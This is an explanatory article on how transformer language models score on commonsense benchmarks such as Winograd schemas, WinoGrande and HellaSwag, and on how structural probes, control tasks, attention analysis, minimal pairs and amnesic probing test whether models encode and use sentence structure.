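# Structural Knowledge and Shortcuts in Transformer Performance on Commonsense Benchmarks

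## What commonsense benchmarks ask and how transformers are scored on them

A commonsense benchmark is a fixed set of questions meant to require everyday knowledge that the text does not state. Typical questions ask what "it" refers to in a sentence, what a person will probably do next, or which of two household methods would work. Researchers use these tests to compare computer systems with people because people find the questions easy and a program can mark the answers. Transformer language models, the kind of neural network behind current chatbots, now answer most of the questions correctly. The scores don't show whether a model chose the right option by working out how the things in a sentence relate to one another or by following a cue that happens to appear with the right option in that test.

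### The transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that holds what the network has computed about that token so far. In BERT, which Google released in 2018, the list has 768 numbers in the base version and 1,024 in the large version. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them in two steps. First, attention heads move information between tokens. For every token, each head computes weights over the tokens in the text and adds a weighted mix of their information to that token's vector. Then a feed-forward layer, which is a small network, transforms each token's vector separately. Information about "trophy" can therefore reach the position of a later "it" only through attention heads. After the last layer, the model converts a vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

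GPT models process text from left to right and are trained to predict the next token. The vector for each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. BERT and its successor RoBERTa are masked models, trained to recover hidden tokens from the words on both sides. The difference matters for pronouns. If a sentence ends "because it's too big", a left-to-right model computes the same vector for "it" as it would if the sentence ended in "small", so it has to work out what the pronoun refers to at later tokens.

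This first training, on very large amounts of ordinary text, is called pretraining. Developers may follow it with fine-tuning, further training on examples of one task, such as several thousand benchmark questions with their answers. A zero-shot test uses the model without fine-tuning and shows it no solved examples. A few-shot test includes a handful of solved examples in the prompt but leaves the network unchanged.

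### Winograd schemas

The best-known test of this kind goes back to a pair of sentences in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis, about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed in 2010 to make a whole examination out of such pairs. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, set out the rules two years later. Their first example is this:

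- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or short phrase, which changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The pronoun has to fit both candidates grammatically, and an untrained reader should find the answer obvious. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so guessing earns 50%.

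Choosing at random which twin to ask keeps simple rules from beating chance on average. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun, or always picks the grammatical subject, gives the same answer for both twins and so gets exactly one of them right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a history of the test, describes the word that changes as the only clue to the correct answer.

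That word might still give the answer away by association, so Levesque and his co-authors took two precautions. They excluded pairs such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" (or "carcinogenic"), where only one candidate can have the property. They also changed a sentence in which a racecar zooms by a school bus because it was going "so fast", replacing the racecar with a delivery truck because racecars and speed often appear together in text. They argued that, without such cases, a large text corpus "would likely not help much", as long as nobody had posted the answers on the web. Words like "give" and "receive" appear in very similar contexts, they reasoned, but swapping one for the other reverses the answer.

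The argument depends on what counts as a statistical method. Levesque and his colleagues meant how often words occur near one another, roughly measured with a search engine. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the three original authors, now call that notion of frequency much too simple because it ignores context. A language model estimates the probability of a word given everything before it (or around it), and the twin-sentence argument does not show that such an estimate must be equal for the trophy and the suitcase.

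### Five more benchmarks

Good Winograd schemas are slow to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, produced about three an hour, and the standard set, WSC273, has only 273 sentences. Most later benchmarks are far larger, and most come with training questions.

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) is the benchmark most similar to the Winograd Schema Challenge. Paid crowd workers wrote twin sentences with a blank in place of the pronoun. In one item, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, and the model must decide which had less time to get ready for school. The benchmark has about 44,000 questions, including a core set of 12,282 left after adversarial filtering, which removes items that a trained classifier answers easily. The filter often removed one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues counted a third of the remaining questions as having no twin, while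 Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Pairing no longer protects those questions against rules based on position, such as always choosing the first name.

In *HellaSwag*, a model has to choose the right continuation of a short scene from four endings. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took the scenes from video captions and the how-to site WikiHow, and combined each true ending with three written by a language model. In one scene, a woman is chasing a dog around outside, trying to give it a bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet before it runs off again. The wrong endings stay on topic but make little sense. For example, one wrong ending to a passage about driving has the driver stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

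Social IQA questions are about people's motives and reactions. In one item from *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), Alex has spilled freshly made food all over the floor, and the question is what Alex will want to do next: taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. The set has 37,588 such questions, each with three answer choices.

Each Physical IQA (PIQA) question gives a practical goal and two methods to choose between, which often differ by only a word or two. For example, the goal might be to make an outdoor pillow, and the choice is whether to blow into a tin can or a trash bag before tying it with a rubber band. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (*PIQA*, 2019) chose this subject because people rarely write such facts down, so they might be missing from the text a model is trained on.

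COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, is older and smaller, with 1,000 questions about causes and results. In one item on its official page, Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, the premise is "I tipped the bottle" and the two choices for the result are that the liquid in the bottle froze or that it poured out.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance (%) | People (%) | Best model at the time (%) |
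|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50 | 94.0 | 79.1 (RoBERTa) |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25 | 95.6 | 47.3 (BERT-Large) |
| Social IQA | 3 | 33.3 | 84.4 | 64.5 (BERT-large) |
| PIQA | 2 | 50 | 94.9 | 77.1 (RoBERTa) |
| COPA | 2 | 50 | 100 | almost 85 |

The model scores date from 2019. The COPA figures come from *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024), which gives the best result at the time COPA joined SuperGLUE, a widely used set of language tests. Comparisons with the column for people need care, because on Social IQA individual workers disagreed with the official answer about one time in six. A model that scores 90% there agrees with the answer key more often than the workers did, which may or may not mean that it understands people better.

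### From probabilities to a score

The 2019 scores mostly come from fine-tuned models. For Social IQA, Sap and colleagues joined the context, the question and one of the three answers into a single text and ran it through BERT. They then fed the vector of a special marker token into a small added network that outputs one number. They repeated this for each answer and chose the one with the highest number. Fine-tuning on 33,000 questions adjusted both BERT and the added network.

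Zero-shot tests need another route, because nobody has trained the model to output a choice. The usual one is log-likelihood scoring: the evaluator takes as the model's answer the option to which the model gives the highest probability. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the procedure as their widely used testing software carries it out. Let *x* be the question and let an option *a* consist of the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. The model gives a probability for each token of the option, given the question and the option's earlier tokens. The evaluator adds up the logarithms and, in the averaged version, divides by the number of tokens:

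$$s(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

Take the bottle item, treat each word as one token, and leave out the full stops. Both options begin "The liquid in the bottle". Suppose a model gives those five words the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. It then gives "froze" 0.04, "poured" 0.06, and "out" after "poured" 0.5. (All the numbers are invented.) With natural logarithms the result is:

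| Option | Shared words | Remaining words | Sum | Tokens | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| …froze | −3.547 | −3.219 | −6.766 | 6 | −1.128 |
| …poured out | −3.547 | −3.507 | −7.054 | 7 | −1.008 |

The mean selects "poured out", which is correct. The plain sum selects "froze", even though the model gives "poured" a higher probability, because each additional token lowers the sum and the correct answer is one word longer. The same probabilities therefore count as a success or a failure depending on whether the sum is divided by the number of tokens, which many papers do not mention.

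Dividing by length does not always remove the effect of length on the score. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found a visible correlation in HellaSwag between a text's length and its likelihood, whether the likelihood was summed, averaged per token or averaged per byte. Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question, so that a phrase does not score higher just for being common. Winograd sentences allow a neater method. The evaluator replaces the pronoun with each candidate and compares the probability of "…because the trophy is too big" with that of "…because the suitcase is too big", so the two texts differ only in the noun.

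Evaluators can also list all the options in the prompt with letters and compare the probabilities of "A" and "B". The model then has to match an answer to a label. Biderman and colleagues tried both formats on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), rose from 50.1% to 72.4% when the options had letters. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older and larger model, fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, close to chance. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, likewise found that scoring the answer text suits small models, and that letters become competitive as models grow. In one of their comparisons, the ranking of six Norwegian models largely reversed between two defensible sets of choices about format, length correction and averaging. A gap of a few points between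 two published scores may therefore come entirely from how the models were scored.

### Scores since 2016

The Winograd Schema Challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. In the preliminary round, six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems from books and other existing texts. The organisers expected these problems to be easier than true Winograd schemas. The best system scored 58%. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge that fitted the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones.

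Kocijan and colleagues trace later results on WSC273. In 2018 a rule-based system that searched the web for similar situations reached 57.1%, the first result above chance on the whole set. The same year Trinh and Le reached 63.7% by the substitution method described above, using 14 recurrent networks, a type of language model older than the transformer. GPT-2, a transformer, scored 70.7% in 2019 with the same method and no fine-tuning. In May 2019 BERT reached 72.5% after fine-tuning on other pronoun problems, and by November RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande, had reached 90.1%. People score about 92% on a large part of the same collection, although one study found 86.5%.

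The jump of nearly 18 points within six months came with a better pretrained model and some 40,000 new training questions in almost the same format as the test. Because both changed at once, the result is hard to interpret. RoBERTa may have learned from WinoGrande how to apply knowledge it already had, or it may have learned regularities in how people write such questions. GPT-3's score of 88.3% in 2020 weakens the second explanation, because nobody fine-tuned GPT-3 on pronoun problems. However, GPT-3's web training data might have included the test.

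The original Winograd Schema Challenge paper predicted that clever tricks with words or groups of words would not work. In *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*, Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020), including Davis and Morgenstern, who also co-wrote the original paper, declared that prediction false, at least for the sentences published with it. They did not conclude that the machines had common sense.

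WinoGrande stayed difficult for somewhat longer. A fine-tuned model passed 91% in 2021. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists scores for general models without that fine-tuning, ranging from 66.6% for Pythia 12B to 87.5% for GPT-4 with a few examples in the prompt, with the largest Llama 2 at 80.2%. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (September 2026) reports 91.4% on WinoGrande and 95.5% on HellaSwag. Jev's HellaSwag score matches human performance within the margin of error, but its WinoGrande score is still slightly below the human score of 94%.

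Developers still report these tests, at least for small open models. *Think Twice*, the October 2026 technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, compares base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. These models, including recent releases such as Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 12B, score from about 61% to 71% on WinoGrande and from 76% to 82% on PIQA. RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, scored higher than all of them on WinoGrande in 2019, but it had been fine-tuned on the benchmark's own training questions, so the comparison reflects fine-tuning more than seven years of progress. Small models still have room to improve on these tests, which is probably one reason developers keep using the tests. Qian and colleagues describe developers who train small models on several candidate datasets and choose the dataset whose model scores best.

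Outsiders have a harder time checking the scores of large commercial models. Biderman and colleagues point out that many commercial APIs do not return the probabilities that log-likelihood scoring requires. Evaluators then have to either extract an answer from generated text, which adds its own variation, or accept the developer's figure.

### What a right answer leaves open

Sakaguchi and colleagues, whose model held the record in 2019, asked whether such models had acquired common sense or whether the tests overestimated them. This is hard to determine because several quite different internal processes can produce the same answer. A model that picks "the trophy" may have represented the trophy as the thing that should go inside and the suitcase as the container, and combined this with the fact that an object must be smaller than what holds it. It may instead have learned that "too big"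 follows "trophy" more often than "suitcase" in sentences with roughly this structure. Or the sentence and its answer may have been in its training data, which is quite likely for this example because articles about AI have cited it hundreds of times.

Four terms help distinguish these possibilities. Structural knowledge is information in a model about how the words of a sentence, or the things the sentence describes, are related. An artefact is a feature of a dataset that predicts the right answer but is unrelated to the ability tested, such as a habit of the question writers. A shortcut is a way of answering that relies on an artefact or a surface association and fails when that cue is removed. Competence, as distinct from performance on one test, is an ability that holds across wordings, formats and new cases.

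The racecar example shows why a shortcut is defined partly by its failures. Racecars are fast, and knowing this gives the right answer to what "it" refers to in "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast." If "zoomed by" is changed to "fell behind", the answer becomes the school bus, but the association between racecars and speed still favors the racecar. A model with only that association gets one of the two sentences right, while a model that also uses the relation between the vehicles can get both.

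A model may follow the relations in one item and an association in the next, and on a single item both may raise the probability of the same word. Models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how much they rely on shortcuts. For example, on a two-option test, a model that solves 40% of the items competently, gets another 30% right by shortcuts, and guesses on the rest has an expected score of 40 + 30 + 15 = 85%. A second model that solves 70% competently, uses no shortcuts, and guesses on the rest has the same expected score. If someone rewrites the items so that the associations no longer favour either option, the second model stays at 85% and the first drops to 70%. If the rewritten associations favour the wrong option, the first model drops to 55%.

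## How sentence structure is found in a transformer's internal vectors

If a model has structural knowledge of a sentence, the vectors its layers compute should contain that knowledge. The numbers in a vector have no labels, so researchers can't read the structure directly. Instead, they train a probe, a small classifier or linear map that predicts a chosen property from the vectors, and check its predictions on new sentences. For grammar, the property is often the sentence's dependency tree.

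### Dependency trees

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to its head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "Dogs often chase cats", "dogs" depends on "chase" as its subject, "cats" as its object and "often" as an adverb. The verb has no head and is the root of the tree. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "dogs" and "cats" are two links apart.

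Words that are close together in a sentence can be far apart in its syntax tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method described next, uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but in the tree "store" is four links from "was", while "chef" is only one link away. Tracking this structure helps with predicting text, since the next sentence is more likely to describe the chef stocking up than leaving an empty store.

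The tree for the trophy sentence shows "trophy" as the subject of "fit" and "suitcase" in the phrase after "in", but it contains no information about their sizes.

### The structural probe

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether whole syntax trees can be recovered from the distances between word vectors. The tree distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, because two words are linked when their distance is 1. A distance between vectors that matches the tree distance is therefore enough to recover the tree.

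The ordinary distance between two vectors won't do, since the vectors also hold information about meaning, spelling and much else. Hewitt and Manning first multiply every vector by a matrix *B*, which can keep the part that relates to grammar and discard the rest. For words *i* and *j* with vectors *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, the squared distance after this mapping is

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

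The training data are newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection that linguists have annotated with their grammatical structure. The language model stays fixed, and only the numbers in *B* change. Training looks for the *B* that makes the squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances *d*ₜ, over all pairs of words in all sentences *s*:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\Big|$$

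Dividing by the squared sentence length |*s*|² keeps long sentences from dominating. For a new sentence, the researchers compute all the squared distances and take the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of the treebank's links that this tree contains, ignoring their direction. A second map is trained so that the squared length of a word's mapped vector matches the word's depth in the tree. This map recovers the root and the directions of the links.

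### A four-word example

Suppose a model has the following vectors for "Dogs often chase cats", and the trained *B* keeps the first two numbers and drops the third. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Word | Vector | After *B* |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1.0, 0.0, 3.0) | (1.0, 0.0) |
| often | (0.7, 0.8, −2.0) | (0.7, 0.8) |
| chase | (0.0, 0.0, −1.0) | (0.0, 0.0) |
| cats | (−0.9, 0.3, 2.8) | (−0.9, 0.3) |

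The third number is high for both animals. In the full vectors "dogs" is therefore much closer to "cats" (squared distance 3.74) than to its own verb (17). After *B*, the distances look more like the tree:

| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance after *B* |
|---|---|---|
| dogs – often | 2 | 0.73 |
| chase – cats | 1 | 0.90 |
| dogs – chase | 1 | 1.00 |
| often – chase | 1 | 1.13 |
| often – cats | 2 | 2.81 |
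| dogs – cats | 2 | 3.70 |

The spanning tree starts with the shortest link and adds the next shortest each time, skipping any that joins words already connected. Here the first three rows connect all four words. Two of the three links are right, but "often" is linked to "dogs" instead of "chase", so the UUAS is 2/3, or 67%. Linking each word to the next one scores the same on this sentence.

With one more dimension, the fit could be perfect. If "chase" is at the origin and the other three words are each one unit away along perpendicular axes, then by Pythagoras each of the three is at squared distance 1 from the verb and 2 from each of the other two, exactly as in the tree. Unsquared distances can't do this for three words, because two points that are both 1 from the verb and 2 from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, which leaves no place for a third. Hewitt and Manning say they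 squared the distances because it consistently worked better.

### Scores against the baselines

A UUAS means little without knowing what the same probe scores on vectors that contain no parse. Hewitt and Manning compared BERT and ELMo, a slightly older language model built from recurrent networks, with four baselines:

| What the tree comes from | UUAS (%) | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
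| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| The same, through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The most informative comparison is between ELMo and the untrained recurrent layer, which is the same size as ELMo's and mixes information between words, but has random weights. ELMo's 17-point lead therefore comes from pretraining. BERT-large leads the same baseline by almost 23 points, although about one link in six is still wrong. The information is also compact, since letting *B* keep more than 64 or 128 of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions brought no further gain.

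Structural probes recover sentence structure best from layers near the middle of the network. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained these probes on 32 transformers with up to eight billion parameters and found the same pattern, with the peak usually in the first half of the layers.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself a trained model, so given some 40,000 annotated sentences, it might learn the grammar from them and use the vectors only to identify the words. High accuracy would then reflect what the probe had learned and reveal very little about the language model.

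Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to test whether a probe's accuracy comes from memorising. They train the same kind of probe on the real task and on a control task with random labels. If the real task is to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Pretraining cannot have put these random tags into the vectors, so a probe can succeed on the control task only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

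For tree links, the control task assigns each word one of three random rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The results for the first layer of ELMo were:

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
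| Finding each word's head | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Finding each word's head | Network with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The two part-of-speech probes are equally accurate, but the neural network probe memorises random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point, so most of the capacity was unnecessary.

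Measuring selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about which layer represents parts of speech better. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer and that the probe uses word identity to predict parts of speech.

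They did not run the control on the structural probe. The closest probe in their study is the bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, and its selectivity is low, at 6.6 points. A simple mathematical form is therefore not enough to keep a probe from learning the task itself when the task is to find tree links. The untrained baseline is a better safeguard for the structural probe, because it had the same annotated sentences to learn from and still reached only 59.8%.

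### Grammar or meaning

A probe could also recover the tree through meaning. If it learns which nouns typically go with which verbs, such as "dog" with "chase", it will place many links correctly without any representation of grammar. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed these cues by testing trained probes on grammatical sentences made of invented words. One probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. On a second probe, BERT's advantage over a baseline shrank by 53%. A good part of the original scores therefore seems to depend on familiar words, though some of the drop may have come from how the models handle unfamiliar strings.

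Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predicted BERT's vectors from a list of grammatical and other features, rather than predicting grammar from the vectors. They then left out one group of features at a time. Removing the syntactic features made the predictions worse even when the list still included each word's identity, so the syntactic features predict something that word identity alone does not. Removing the word information made the predictions worse by a larger amount. The syntactic group also includes the word's position and the sentence's length, which BERT could encode without any grammar, so the result probably overstates how much of the vector is about structure.

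Probe accuracy also depends on the grammatical feature being tested. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) relates a structural probe's accuracy on each grammatical relation to the distance between the linked words and to how varied the head words are. The pattern is stable across five models, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) systematically reviews 147 probing studies and statistically analyzes 1,577 results. Reported accuracy is higher for parts of speech and agreement, and lower for negation, hierarchical structure and argument structure (which participants a verb takes and in what roles). Argument structure matters a great deal for Winograd schemas because the answer often depends on who did what to whom.

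### Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

Attention heads provide evidence of sentence structure without a trained probe. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined all 144 heads of BERT-base on sentences from the Penn Treebank. For each word, they took the word that received the most attention as the head's prediction and checked whether the sentence's syntax tree links the two. They compared the heads with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed offset, such as the next word or the one two places back.

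| Relation | Best attention head (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessor and the thing possessed | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The best of 144 heads may score well partly by luck, but luck could hardly explain a lead of 47 points on direct objects. In that head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to a separator token at the end of the text. Clark and colleagues interpret attention to the separator as a way for the head to do nothing when the relation doesn't apply.

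No single attention head captures all of the grammar, and subjects, which matter for most pronoun questions, are among the relations that individual heads identify less well. To measure how much grammar the heads capture together, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on a weighted combination of all of them. For 61% of words, the probe correctly identified the word that each depends on grammatically. This rose to 77% when the weights could vary with the two words involved. A probe that used word vectors and the distances between words, without BERT, reached 58%.

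One head also tends to link a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of the same one. It chose a correct earlier mention for 64% of pronouns, compared with 29% for always taking the nearest mention and 70% for a simple rule-based system. That system relies partly on matching number and gender. Winograd schemas are designed so that number and gender don't identify the answer, so the 64% is weak evidence of how well the head would choose between "trophy" and "suitcase".

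### Minimal pairs

Researchers can also test a model's grammar without examining its internal vectors, by comparing the probabilities it gives to whole sentences. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), does this with minimal pairs such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, grouped into 12 areas of English grammar.

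A program fills templates written by linguists with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The two sentences of a pair have the same length in vocabulary items and differ in at most one of them. The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\log P(\text{acceptable}_k) > \log P(\text{unacceptable}_k)\big]$$

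Here **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and log *P* is the sum of the token log-probabilities. The score needs no length correction because the design keeps the lengths equal. For masked models such as BERT, Agarwal and colleagues instead use the pseudo-log-likelihood, the sum of each token's log-probability given all the others.

| Area | Five-word statistics (%) | GPT-2 (%) | Individual people (%) |
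|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("girls… themselves") | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Argument structure | 71.9 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Quantifiers ("fewer than", "at most") | 53.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Limits on forming questions (islands) | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All areas | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

The first column shows scores for a model that uses only the frequencies of sequences of up to five words. This model scores at chance on reflexives, where GPT-2 is almost perfect, so GPT-2 must be using more than short word sequences there. GPT-2 leads by only six points on argument structure, where many items may not require any representation of sentence structure.

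*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but point out that both members of a pair are equally odd. The oddness may even help separate grammar from everyday knowledge, since knowing what people usually do gives no clue to the answer. The lack of variety is the more serious problem, because a model can score well on a set of 1,000 pairs by handling only a few sentence patterns.

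BLiMP measures whether a model assigns higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a minimally different ungrammatical one. Probes measure what can be extracted from a model's vectors, but they don't establish whether the model uses the structure they find.

### A distinction that dependency trees leave out

Structural probes are trained on dependency trees, so their scores don't measure any structure that the trees omit. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) looked for a distinction from generative grammar, the linguistic tradition that began with Noam Chomsky. In recent versions of the theory, the grammar builds a sentence in chunks called phases. Once a phase is complete, later steps can reach only its outer edge. A question word like "what" starts as the object of a verb further down the sentence and must cross the phase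 boundaries to reach the front.

Chen and Chin generated 1,000 sets of three questions, such as these:

| Question | Boundaries that "what" crosses | Tree distance from "him/he" to "eat/ate" | Probe distance between the same words |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | 1 | baseline |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | 1 | longer |
| What did she think he ate? | 3 | 1 | shorter |

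They trained ordinary structural probes on every layer of 13 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and then applied the same probes to the questions. In all 13 models, at most layers, the distance between "him" and "eat" was longer than the baseline with "expect" and shorter with "think". If the vectors held only dependency distances, it would have been the same in all three questions. The differences are modest, typically 0.1 to 0.3 against a baseline distance of 2 to 3.

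The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one, because the two words are adjacent in both the first and third questions. The main verb's meaning could also affect the distance, so Chen and Chin compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?", which share a main verb. The second question again had the longer distance in every model.

The shorter distance between "he" and "ate" might instead come from their close grammatical match, since only "he ate" pairs a subject form with a past-tense verb. To test this, Chen and Chin replaced a vector inside the model as it processed "What did she expect him to eat?". They swapped the early-layer vector at "expect" for the vector at "think" from the matching question, which left the words "him to eat" unchanged. If the later vectors reflect phases, "what" and "him" should move apart, and "him"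 and "eat" should move closer together. The opposite replacement should reverse both changes.

All four predictions held in eight of the 13 models. In three more, one of the two replacements changed both distances as predicted. In the smallest Gemma model and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance between "what" and the subject changed in the wrong direction with both replacements. Replacing a verb with another of the same type had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

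The pattern in the distances is well supported, but the explanation for it is less certain. Phase theory describes which steps a grammar allows, not distances between vectors, so Chen and Chin add the assumption that words inside the same completed phase end up closer together. To explain "he ate", they must also assume that this effect outweighs the opposite effect of a boundary between the two words, and the theory doesn't determine which is larger. The replaced vector also carries everything else the model has computed about "think", including which words usually follow it. The experiment shows that the information in this vector changes later vectors in a specific way, but Chen and Chin leave open whether the model's behaviour relies on the structure.

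### Relations between the things described

Many commonsense questions depend on both grammar and relations in the described situation, such as which object is inside which. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) extended the structural probe to such relations. The models read short descriptions like "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." Other descriptions covered family trees, metro maps, the order of numerical variables, and who helps or follows whom.

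Their probe again maps the vectors with a matrix, which is trained so that the distance between two mapped vectors shows how closely two things are related. The direction from one vector to the other shows the type of relation, such as "left of" or "below". Related things tend to appear near each other in the text, so the probe could guess which things are related from their positions alone. The researchers therefore added a list of all the things, in a fixed order, to the end of the text and took the vectors from that list.

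In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted distances had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. For types of relation, the correlation was about 0.5 to 0.7. In a copy of the model with random weights, it was near zero. The probe performed well above chance on things that were not in its training data, though clearly less well than on those that were. Changing the vectors along the probe's directions shifted the model's answers to questions about the descriptions.

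Accuracy fell as the descriptions grew. In descriptions of metro maps and of who helps whom, adding two things more than halved the score for relation types. These texts also stated every relation outright, whereas a commonsense question leaves some for the reader to supply.

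## Whether models use the sentence structure they encode

A probe can read a property accurately from a vector even if the rest of the model doesn't use that property. Suppose a word's vector has two numbers, and the second is 1 for plural words and −1 for singular ones. A probe that reads the second number identifies plurals perfectly. If the model's next step adds twice the first number to zero times the second, setting the second number to zero doesn't change the result. If it adds twice the first number to three times the second, the same change shifts the result by 3, which may change the model's answer. Because the probe is equally accurate in both cases, researchers tell them apart with causal interventions, in which they change an internal vector and measure how the model's answer changes.

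### Removing a property from the vectors

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties by deleting them. They train a linear probe for a property such as part of speech. The probe's weights pick out certain directions, and the researchers remove those directions from every vector. For a single direction *u* of length 1, the vector *h* becomes

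$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

A second probe can often still find traces of the property, so they also remove the directions that probe uses. They repeat this until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. The model then predicts words from the cleaned vectors, and a drop in accuracy suggests BERT was relying on the property.

Removing any directions from a vector can hurt a model's predictions, so the researchers also remove the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows results for BERT-base's last layer. In these tests, the input included the words BERT had to predict, so it got 94% right before any removal.

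| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Type of dependency link | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
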